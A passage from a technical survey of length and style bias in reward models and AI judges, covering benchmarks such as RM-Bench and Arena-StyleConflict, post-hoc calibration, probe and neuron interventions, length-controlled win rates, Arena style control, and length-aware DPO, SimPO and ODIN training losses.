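The first assumption is also harder to meet for length, because a rewriter that makes a text longer has to add something, often information. Lengthening then adds facts while shortening removes them, so the errors differ by direction, and a second rewrite can't cancel that difference. Yang, Hou and Yang avoided the rewriter by adding a fixed passage as padding, but the result applies only to that kind of padding. The method also doesn't suit some features at all. For example, when GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes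 sound negative, the rewritten question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

*BiasReducer* handles rewriting errors differently. It trains a small network to represent named features of a response, such as length and confidence, and reserves one dimension for changes common to different kinds of rewriting. This helps keep the effect of rewriting itself from being mistaken for an effect of length.

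### Comparing models with people

Editing an answer to change one feature shows how its score responds, but not whether people respond the same way. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested both. For each of five features, they used RATE's double rewriting to make 100 pairs of answers in which one answer had more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and three AI judges.

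The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The figure for people is 30 of the 89 pairs on which they reached a majority, so its sampling error is about 10 points either way. The difference is too large to be chance, but the raters did not agree closely. Their agreement on length was 72%, on a measure that can't fall below 67% because it counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so the three raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Many of the longer versions may also have contained extra information, as in the exercise example, which makes it harder to say whether the models or the people were right.

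The reward models did worst on jargon, choosing the more technical version 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. If the models and people had chosen independently at those rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half, so the models' choices on this feature matched people's preferences no better than chance. People may have disliked the technical versions because the researchers' instructions asked for wording suited to a technical audience, while the questions came from ordinary users.

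Vague answers made many broad statements instead of a few specific ones. The reward models scored them higher about 61% of the time, far more often than people preferred them, and the models' choices again differed from people's on more than half the pairs. The questions were about research on language processing, so the researchers judged these pairs themselves. They agreed with each other more than the raters did on any other feature, but they knew what the study was about.

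The reward models and people largely agreed about lists. The models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, people chose it about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. If lists are irrelevant to quality, the models and people share the same bias, and comparing them can't reveal it. It is also somewhat unclear how the researchers made these pairs, because the printed instruction for removing structure is instead an instruction to remove agreeable language, probably due to a copying error.

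Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. People chose the more sycophantic answer in about half of the pairs. The reward models chose it slightly less often, while the AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing a reward model with an AI judge could therefore increase this bias while reducing another.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. People chose the answer with jargon far less often in the edited pairs. The two sets had different questions and raters, but the contrast would make sense if experts tend to use technical terms and give better answers. A reward model could learn to reward jargon because it usually accompanies expertise, and then keep rewarding it in answers that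 lack expertise.

### Benchmarks that set style against quality

Building edited pairs takes work, so many developers rely on a public benchmark. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong response. For code and mathematics, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers, and people checked the results. For safety, the right response is to refuse harmful requests and properly answer those that only sound harmful.

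GPT-4o then produced three versions of every response: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings, lists or other formatting. Pairing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right response is more elaborate in style than the wrong one in three easy comparisons, matches it in three normal ones, and is less elaborate in three hard ones.

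In one example, a correct answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat got a reward of 4.48 from one model. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause to the wrong answer raised the reward to 4.66.

A scorer that used only style would get all of the easy comparisons right, half of the normal ones and none of the hard ones, while one that ignored style would do about equally well on all three. The table gives the percentages correct and the year researchers reported them.

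| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
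| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training pairs (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The 2025 models come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which attributes their performance mainly to better preference data. The larger model is much more accurate on hard comparisons than its 2024 predecessor, but it still scores over 20 points higher when style favors the right answer.

Hard accuracy alone can be misleading. SOLAR nearly matches the larger 2025 Skywork model on hard accuracy, but SOLAR does worse on easy comparisons than on hard ones, so it seems to penalize elaborate answers.

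The two Gemma rows come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which changed the weights of the training pairs to reduce reliance on style. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and normal accuracy fell slightly. The new model relies less on style but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so the RM-Bench scores are not an independent test of the result.

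Liu and colleagues used four reward models, and the policies trained with them, to test whether benchmark scores are related to how trained policies perform. Reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat tended to produce policies whose results depended less on length and formatting. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the benchmark's correlation with policy performance was .55, compared with .21 for the older benchmark RewardBench. Both correlations are imprecise because the study used so few models.

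Hard accuracy also depends on how researchers average it. InternLM2-7B scored 45.1% in the original study and 58.3% in *BiasReducer*. The original study gave the four subjects equal weight, while *BiasReducer* counted every pair equally. A third of the pairs are about safety, and InternLM2 got 77% of those right, compared with 19% in chat. Weighting the subjects equally lowers the *BiasReducer* figure to 46.9%, so most of the difference comes from the averaging.

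RM-Bench consists of rewritten texts, and a summary may leave out the sentence that made an answer wrong. Arena-StyleConflict, which *BiasReducer* introduced in September 2026, uses real answers instead. It draws on about 140,000 human votes from a public arena, limited to English, single-turn conversations that did not involve code and had a clear winner. The dataset is a sample of 1,000 pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting.

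They used the set to test their own correction, which edits the last layer of a reward model. This layer computes the score as $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the response and $w$ is a list of weights. If $C$ is the covariance between $h$ and a measure of some feature, such as length, the edited weights are

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ makes the covariance between the score and the feature zero on the data used to estimate $C$. This would also remove any part of the covariance that reflects quality, so the researchers chose $\lambda$ for each feature by limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on other preference pairs. For a new dataset, the method selects features by how strongly they vary with the reward and how much each edit would change the scores. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each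 model agreed with the benchmark before and after the edits.

| Reward model | RM-Bench hard, before | After | Arena-StyleConflict, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 66.9 | 22.9 | 39.7 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 | 54.1 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 55.4 | 20.3 | 56.1 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3 | 63.9 | 50.7 | 69.6 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 | 63.9 | 34.1 | 45.2 |
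| Average | 52.5 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 50.8 |

A model can score well on one benchmark and poorly on the other. Before the edits, the Skywork model had the highest hard accuracy on RM-Bench and the second-lowest score on Arena-StyleConflict. Most answers in RM-Bench are checkable, while Arena-StyleConflict relies on a single person's vote for each comparison, which may be careless or a matter of taste.

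The Arena-StyleConflict scores are also difficult to interpret because the researchers selected only pairs in which the shorter answer won. A scorer that always picked the shorter answer would get 100%. Suppose voters chose the longer answer 60% of the time overall, and nothing else about the answers helped predict their choice. The most accurate predictor would always pick the longer answer, and it would score zero on this benchmark. A low score is therefore weak evidence of bias, and a higher score after an edit could mean either that the model judges content better or that it has become less favorable to long answers in general. Testing the same model on pairs where the longer answer won, as RM-Bench's easy comparisons do, would help distinguish these explanations.

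## Correcting scores for length and style after training

Once an audit has shown that a scorer favors long responses, the quickest remedy is to adjust its scores after the fact, which requires little or no retraining. E-rater, by contrast, normalized for length within the program itself by dividing errors by word count. It is hard to know how much to subtract when adjusting scores after the fact.

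### Subtracting the whole effect of length

The simplest correction fits a straight line of score against length and subtracts it. The German and Swiss essays that Fleckenstein and colleagues studied show what can go wrong. With everything in standard deviations, their results give an essay's score as roughly

$$s = 0.41\,\ell + 0.56\,p + e,$$

where $\ell$ is length, $p$ is the student's proficiency and $e$ is everything else. Length and proficiency correlate .36, so a regression on length alone also credits length with part of the effect of proficiency. It would find a slope of about

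$$0.41 + 0.56 \times 0.36 = 0.61.$$

Subtracting $0.61\,\ell$ from the score leaves $-0.20\,\ell + 0.56\,p + e$. The corrected score no longer correlates with length, so it would pass an audit that checked only the correlation. But if two students are equally proficient and one writes an essay that is a standard deviation longer, the longer essay now scores 0.20 standard deviations lower. This is overcorrection, which means removing the construct-relevant part of a feature's effect along with the irrelevant part.

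The calculation assumes that the relationships are linear, that nothing else affects both length and score, and that all of the 0.41 is bias. The last assumption is doubtful because proficiency is an incomplete measure of essay quality. If some of the 0.41 reflects skill in building an argument, the right amount to subtract is even smaller, and the overcorrection is larger than 0.20.

Even a correction of the right size can make a score less accurate. If these two predictors were the whole model, the raw score would correlate .71 with proficiency. Subtracting $0.41\,\ell$ would lower the correlation to .69, and subtracting $0.61\,\ell$ to .62. Length carries some information about proficiency, which partly makes up for the noise in the score.

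### Calibrating against the average reward at each length

A reward may not rise with length in a straight line. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, therefore subtract a curve. They treat the reward for a response $x$ as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on its length $|x|$:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|).$$

The estimate of the bias $b$ relies on three assumptions. The average true reward must be the same at every length, there must be enough responses of every length, and the bias must change gradually with length. The average observed reward at a given length then differs from the bias only by a constant, which cancels when two responses are compared.

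The method finds that average by locally weighted regression. For response $i$, it takes a fixed fraction of all the scored responses, those closest to $i$ in length, and gives response $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \left(1 - \left(\frac{d_{ij}}{d_i}\right)^3\right)^3,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the difference in length and $d_i$ is the largest difference in the group. It fits a weighted straight line to their rewards and reads off the value at the length of $i$. After repeating this for every response, it refits the curve a few times with less weight on responses whose rewards are far from it. The calibrated reward is the original reward minus the curve.

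Suppose that answers of about 1,000 characters have an average reward of 2.0 and answers of about 2,000 characters have an average of 2.6. A short answer with a reward of 2.5 is 0.5 above the average for its length, while a long one with a reward of 2.9 is only 0.3 above. The short answer therefore ranks higher after calibration, even though the long one had the higher original reward.

The method needs only scored responses, without labels. A few hundred are enough, and calibrating 300,000 takes about 30 seconds on one processor. Huang and colleagues tested it on 33 reward models, using the pairs in RewardBench. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on average, and changes for individual models ranged from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.0. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from .29 to .02. For comparison, a flat penalty of one point per thousand characters raised accuracy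 by just over two points.

The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because always picking the shorter response would be right 60% of the time in RewardBench, and 90% of the time in its hardest chat questions. The first assumption is therefore false for these data, and almost any correction that lowers the scores of long responses will raise accuracy. Huang and colleagues also multiplied the curve by a constant $\gamma$ before subtracting it. The best value was 1.4, which more than removes the correlation and makes the reward models favor short responses.

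Setting the constant $\gamma$ below 1 is a sensible way to limit overcorrection. In the essay example, $\gamma$ should be at most $0.41/0.61$, or about 0.67. Estimating this limit requires evidence about quality separate from the scored responses.

Huang and colleagues also trained language models on the calibrated rewards. They had the reward model FsfairX score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring, and trained Llama 3 8B on the pairs with DPO. Llama's answers averaged 1,967 characters before training, 2,404 after training on the original rewards, and 1,867 after training on the calibrated ones. Calibration also raised its length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often its answers would beat a baseline's if they were equally long, from 41.8% to 51.4%. With $\gamma$ at 0.6, the figures were 2,194 characters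 and 48.1%.

Another problem is that the curve pools responses to different prompts. In the earlier example of coding and trivia answers, the pooled curve rises with length even though length has no effect among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the curve therefore introduces a bias against the longer of two answers to the same coding request.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

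The correction in *One Bias After Another* comes from comparing long and short correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers had a language model solve each problem many times, kept one correct and one incorrect solution, and had the model rewrite the correct one at greater length. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the verbose correct ones 477.

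The correction works inside the reward model, on the list of numbers $h$ that represents a response just before the model computes its score. The researchers average $h$ over the verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, called a probe. They then remove the part of each response's representation that lies along it:

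$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

If the score is a weighted sum $w^\top h$, the corrected score is

$$w^\top h' = w^\top h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the verbose and concise solutions used to build the probe get the same average score. *BiasReducer* makes the same kind of edit using covariance with a feature, but the probe suits this purpose better because its verbose and concise solutions are equally correct.

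The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct, before | After | Verbose correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
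| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, favored long solutions. Without that preference it did no better than guessing, so its 83.7% accuracy reflected little ability to judge mathematics. The four newer models penalized verbose solutions, perhaps because their developers had curated the training data to reduce length bias. The correction recovered much of the lost accuracy for three of them but little for Skywork-Llama-8B.

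These results also show that a pooled correlation can be misleading. AllenAI-Llama-8B's rewards correlated with length at .37 on the varied responses in RewardBench 2, a later benchmark. A correction based on that figure would lower the scores of long responses, although the model already scored them too low in the controlled comparison.

The length correction only slightly reduced accuracy elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the largest drop for any of the newer models was 1.9 points. The researchers describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals, but their test allowed for a loss of up to five points.

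The researchers made similar probes for other features. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. Removing the direction for hedging nearly eliminated this loss, but it also weakened a reasonable preference for plain correct answers over hedged ones. On mathematics questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer, it had always scored the plain answer higher. After the correction, it did so only 60% of the time.

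Stated confidence is harder to correct because it should depend on whether an answer is right. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well each model's preferred label tracked correctness. Removing the whole direction took mostly bias out of Skywork-Qwen-8B, and the correlation rose from .18 to .39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it took out mostly useful information and the correlation fell from .35 to .13, although removing half the direction did no harm.

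The audit also found that the models favored answers in certain positions in a list, and the probes reduced this bias in some models. Sycophancy and a preference for text typical of particular language models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, were harder to correct. Even on questions they could answer, the models favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this in many cases, but the models also made less use of correct suggestions. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions 16% of the time instead of 37%, but correct suggestions fixed its mistakes only 17% of the time instead of 57%. The preference for text typical of particular models was mostly weak, with correlations averaging about .1 but reaching .37, and a single direction did not capture it well.

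The researchers compared their length correction with Huang and colleagues' calibration by having each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. On general requests, calibration cut the average pooled correlation with length from .32 to .04. But it did not reduce the correlation among answers to the same prompt, a failure that pooling would produce. The absolute value of that correlation averaged .10 before calibration, .12 after it, and .04 with the probes.

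The probes had less effect on which answers the models chose. On mathematics questions, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The general requests required new probes, built from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. The long and short answers did not match on quality, so these probes may also remove some information about quality.

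### Changing individual neurons

The third method, CIRM, changes neuron activations throughout the reward model instead of only at the end. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, target five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They run 500 items from RewardBench through the model and correlate each neuron's activation with each feature. For every feature, they select the $k$ neurons with the highest correlations and the $k$ with the lowest. When the model scores a new response, CIRM replaces each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 items.

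Holding a neuron at its median removes its information about response length, but also any other information it carried. A neuron that tracks length may also track how complete an answer is. To limit this loss, the method chooses $k$ separately for each feature, from 50 to 5,000, based on results on the 500 items. It therefore needs labeled preferences, unlike Huang and colleagues' calibration. The search selected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, and under 0.1% in FsfairX.

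Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with calibration and the flat penalty. The table gives their results for FsfairX and for Llama 3 8B after DPO on pairs that FsfairX labeled. The easy and hard columns give accuracy on RM-Bench's easy and hard comparisons.

| Correction | Easy | Hard | Longer answer preferred in labeled pairs | Policy's average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
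|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 63.2% | 2,368 | 37.8% | 49.7% |
| Flat penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 1,881 | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 41.7% | 1,929 | 43.1% | 47.1% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 63.4% | 2,345 | 39.5% | 51.2% |

Calibration reversed FsfairX's bias. The model had been much more accurate when style favored the right answer, and afterwards it was much more accurate when style favored the wrong one. Its accuracy on comparisons with matched style fell slightly, from 75.7% to 74.1%, so it had not become better at recognizing right answers. Pooling may be part of the reason, because longer answers are no better than shorter ones in RM-Bench.

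The researchers say that CIRM avoids such trade-offs. For FsfairX, it seems to do so mostly by changing very little, since the model scored longer answers higher as often as before. This makes it hard to attribute the higher win rates to less length bias, and they may be partly noise. When the researchers left out only the neurons for exclamation marks, the length-controlled win rate was 37.1%, lower than with no correction.

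CIRM helped GRM more, and it changed many more neurons in that model. Hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, easy accuracy fell by half a point, and the share of pairs in which GRM preferred the longer answer fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. Llama's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, while its answers stayed at about 2,200 characters. The method may improve the choice of pairs a little, but it has not made the trained models noticeably more concise.

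In the table, calibration and the flat penalty both raised the length-controlled win rate and lowered the ordinary one. Which result to believe depends on what it means to control for length.

### Win rates at equal length

Unlike training, evaluation aims to rank models, so the scores of individual responses matter only through their effect on the ranking. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The benchmark strongly favored longer answers. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

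To correct this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the log-odds that the model wins are

$$\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x.$$

The first two terms describe the models' general strength. $\Delta$ is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline (this $\gamma_x$ is unrelated to Huang and colleagues' constant). The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero.

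Suppose, leaving out the instruction term, that a model's strength relative to the baseline is −0.4, its length coefficient is 0.8, and all its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1)$, or 0.61, so the log-odds are 0.21 and the model wins 55% of the time. With the length term set to zero, the log-odds are −0.4 and the win rate is 40%.

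The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from .94 to .98 across 38 models. This improvement could be due to chance (p = .07). If it is real, it suggests that the judge gave length more weight than the voters did, but it can't show that length should have no weight, because the voters may favor length too. Huang and colleagues' calibration did about as well on the same judge's choices, with a correlation of .97.

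A developer could exploit the length coefficient because it is specific to each model. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a good result at equal length. The correction therefore raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large length coefficients lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

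Setting the length difference to zero estimates how the judge would choose if the two models' answers were equally long but otherwise unchanged. The data don't include this comparison for most answers. One version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, and the correction raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%. The corrected rate depends on the regression's predictions for a length the model seldom reached.

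Comparing models at equal length makes sense when length is easy to change and the developer cares about the other qualities of the responses. If one model is wordier only because of an instruction in its prompt, this comparison is a fair way to choose between the two. It also prevents a developer from raising a model's leaderboard rank by prompting it for more detail.

Setting the length term to zero gives the wrong comparison when choosing the right length is part of the task. If someone asks for a one-sentence answer and one model complies while the other writes four paragraphs, the length term absorbs some of the second model's failure, and setting it to zero removes that part from the result. The correction can also discount a model's win on a difficult legal question when the model won by covering an exception that takes another hundred words to explain. Dubois and colleagues call length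 an undesirable mediator, meaning an unwanted route by which a model's identity affects the judge's choice. But extra words can also carry useful information, so the construct statement has to specify whether the effect of length should count.

The comparison is also wrong for predicting which model people will choose, since they will see the answers at their actual lengths. The ordinary win rate in the table above is better suited to that prediction, although it still reflects an AI judge's preferences.

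### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression on users' votes. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that ran it, added style to the regression. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, the probability that the left-hand model wins vote $i$ becomes

$$P(Y_i=1) = \sigma\big(X_i^\top\beta + Z_i^\top\gamma\big).$$

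$X_i$ records which two models competed, and $\beta$ contains the models' strengths. $Z_i$ contains the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, and $\gamma$ contains the effects of those differences. The ranking uses $\beta$ alone, so it compares models as if their answers had the same style.

Arena measures length as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, before scaling. A gap of 20 tokens counts for 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena estimates one length effect for all models. This makes it harder for a developer to manipulate the correction through a single model's answers, but it assumes that an extra hundred words are worth the same from any model.

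After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is observational, so it can't separate length from the substance that comes with it. They give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression would attribute some of that improvement to length and remove it from the model's rank.

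Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also controls for loading time. Chatbot Arena, which became LMArena and is now called Arena, still publishes a style-controlled table for text. Its staff updated the table by hand after a user, andreferretti, reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model was missing.

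According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena dropped style control from its search leaderboard in August 2025 and returned to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This was reasonable, since someone searching for a fact may want a short answer or a list of sources, and an adjustment learned from conversations could be wrong for both.

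In May 2026, Arena added two terms to the regression for text and several other leaderboards. It had begun turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through, and found that users in these comparisons favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. The term for position is easier to justify than the one for length. If Arena assigns sides at random, the better answer is as likely to be on the left as on the right, so subtracting the whole effect of position doesn't remove any real difference in quality.

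## Correcting the training loss and the training pairs

Correcting a finished score doesn't change the model that produced it. With DPO, there is no finished score to correct, because DPO trains the policy directly on preferences. Developers who control the training can instead change the preference loss, the reward model, the training pairs or the reward that the policy receives. Each method requires an assumption about how length relates to quality, because preference data alone isn't enough to determine how much length should count.

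### A length penalty inside DPO

Park and colleagues, who found that DPO doubled the length of a model's answers, also proposed a remedy. They took the usual policy objective and charged a cost of $\alpha$ for every token:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward behind the raters' choices, $|y|$ is the length of the response, and the last term is the policy's divergence from the starting model. The best policy under this objective is

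$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. If $d$ is DPO's usual difference in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response, the new loss is

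$$-\log\sigma\big(d + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

The length term acts as a penalty even though a longer winner lowers the loss, because a lower loss also means that the policy learns less from the pair. The size of the update is proportional to the weight $\sigma(-d-\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|))$. At the start of training $d$ is zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the weight falls to 0.27 if the winner is 200 tokens longer and rises to 0.73 if it is 200 tokens shorter.

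The method assumes that the penalty for an extra token is the same on every prompt, and the developer has to choose its size. An $\alpha$ of 0.005 treats a 200-token difference as worth one point, which would make the longer answer win 73% of the time on length alone. If raters choose it only 64% of the time, the loss is lowest at $d = 0.58 - 1 = -0.42$, so the policy learns to favor the shorter answer. This overcorrects if raters had good reasons for choosing some of the longer answers.

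Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the data. Adding the penalty to otherwise identical training made answers much shorter, and the changes in win rate could have been due to chance. Raising $\beta$ also shortens answers, but at the same average length, the penalty gave win rates nearly 20% higher for conversations and nearly 15% higher for summaries. In one run on conversations, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers and reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch. The run with the penalty kept improving through two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and answers about half as long.

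Later comparisons were less favorable. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tried the penalty in four training setups, and its length-controlled win rates ranged from 0.6 points below ordinary DPO to 2.3 points above. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that the penalty shortened answers by 10–13% in two models that already followed instructions, but lengthened them by 7–13% in two that started from base models. The loss only reweights existing pairs and isn't computed on the policy's own answers, so it can't guarantee their length. Consistent with this, the implicit reward of Park and colleagues' penalized models still rose with length on the models' own answers.

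Another variant, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood so that length affects it less. Its outputs were 10–40% shorter than those of existing methods, and the paper also reports better performance.

### Averaging over tokens

DPO's implicit reward grows with length because it is a sum over tokens. SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues propose, uses an average instead and drops the reference model:

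$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\gamma\big).$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response should outscore the other. In the experiments, values of 2.0 to 2.5 for $\beta$ and 0.5 to 1.5 for $\gamma$ worked well.

A pair of answers with 200 and 400 tokens shows how the losses differ. Suppose training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.02 per token and left the rejected answer's unchanged. For DPO, let $\beta = 0.1$, with a length penalty of 0.005 per token in the penalized version. For SimPO, let $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and let both answers start with the same average log-probability. The table gives the weight $\sigma(\cdot)$ that each loss puts on the pair. The rewards are on different scales, so the weights can be compared only within a row.

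| Loss | 400-token answer preferred | 200-token answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| DPO with length penalty | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| SimPO | 0.61 | 0.61 |

DPO gives the preferred answer a reward of 0.8 if it has 400 tokens and 0.4 if it has 200, so the preference for the longer one counts as closer to learned. The length penalty adds a point in one case and subtracts a point in the other. SimPO's reward difference is 0.04 in both cases. Dividing by length also halves the gradient on each token of the longer answer, so the two answers influence the update equally.

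Averaging over tokens makes the arithmetic neutral about length, but it doesn't remove a preference for length from the labels. If raters chose the longer answer in 64% of pairs, SimPO still trains the policy to imitate the longer answer in those pairs. One way the policy learns this preference is through the token that ends a response. When a 400-token answer beats a 200-token answer, training makes the shorter answer's tokens less probable, including the one that ended it, and makes the policy more likely to continue past token 200.

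The results fit this account. On responses outside the training data, the correlation between average log-probability and length was .34 under SimPO and .59 under DPO. Yet Meng and colleagues note that models trained with DPO gave answers about as long as those trained with SimPO, or slightly shorter. Llama 3 8B's answers fell from an average of 1,899 characters to 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. SimPO made Gemma 2 9B's answers 17% longer, from 1,571 to 1,833 characters.

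SimPO seems to train better models. Its length-controlled win rate was 3.6 to 4.8 points above the best competing method in the four setups. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in one setup and from 32.1% to 19.1% in another, and the models produced long, repetitive text. This shows that a loss without a reference model needs the division. Without either, nothing offsets the lower total log-probability of a long answer, so the model has to inflate the probabilities of long answers before they can score higher than short ones.

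Dropping the reference model also removes the term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with careful tuning, but they warn that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

### Separating length from quality in the reward model

A reward model can learn length and quality as two separate scores. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave theirs two output layers, or heads, that read the same internal representation. One produces a quality reward $r^Q$ and the other a length reward $r^L$. The preference loss uses their sum, so between them the heads have to explain the raters' choices. A second loss pushes them apart:

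$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

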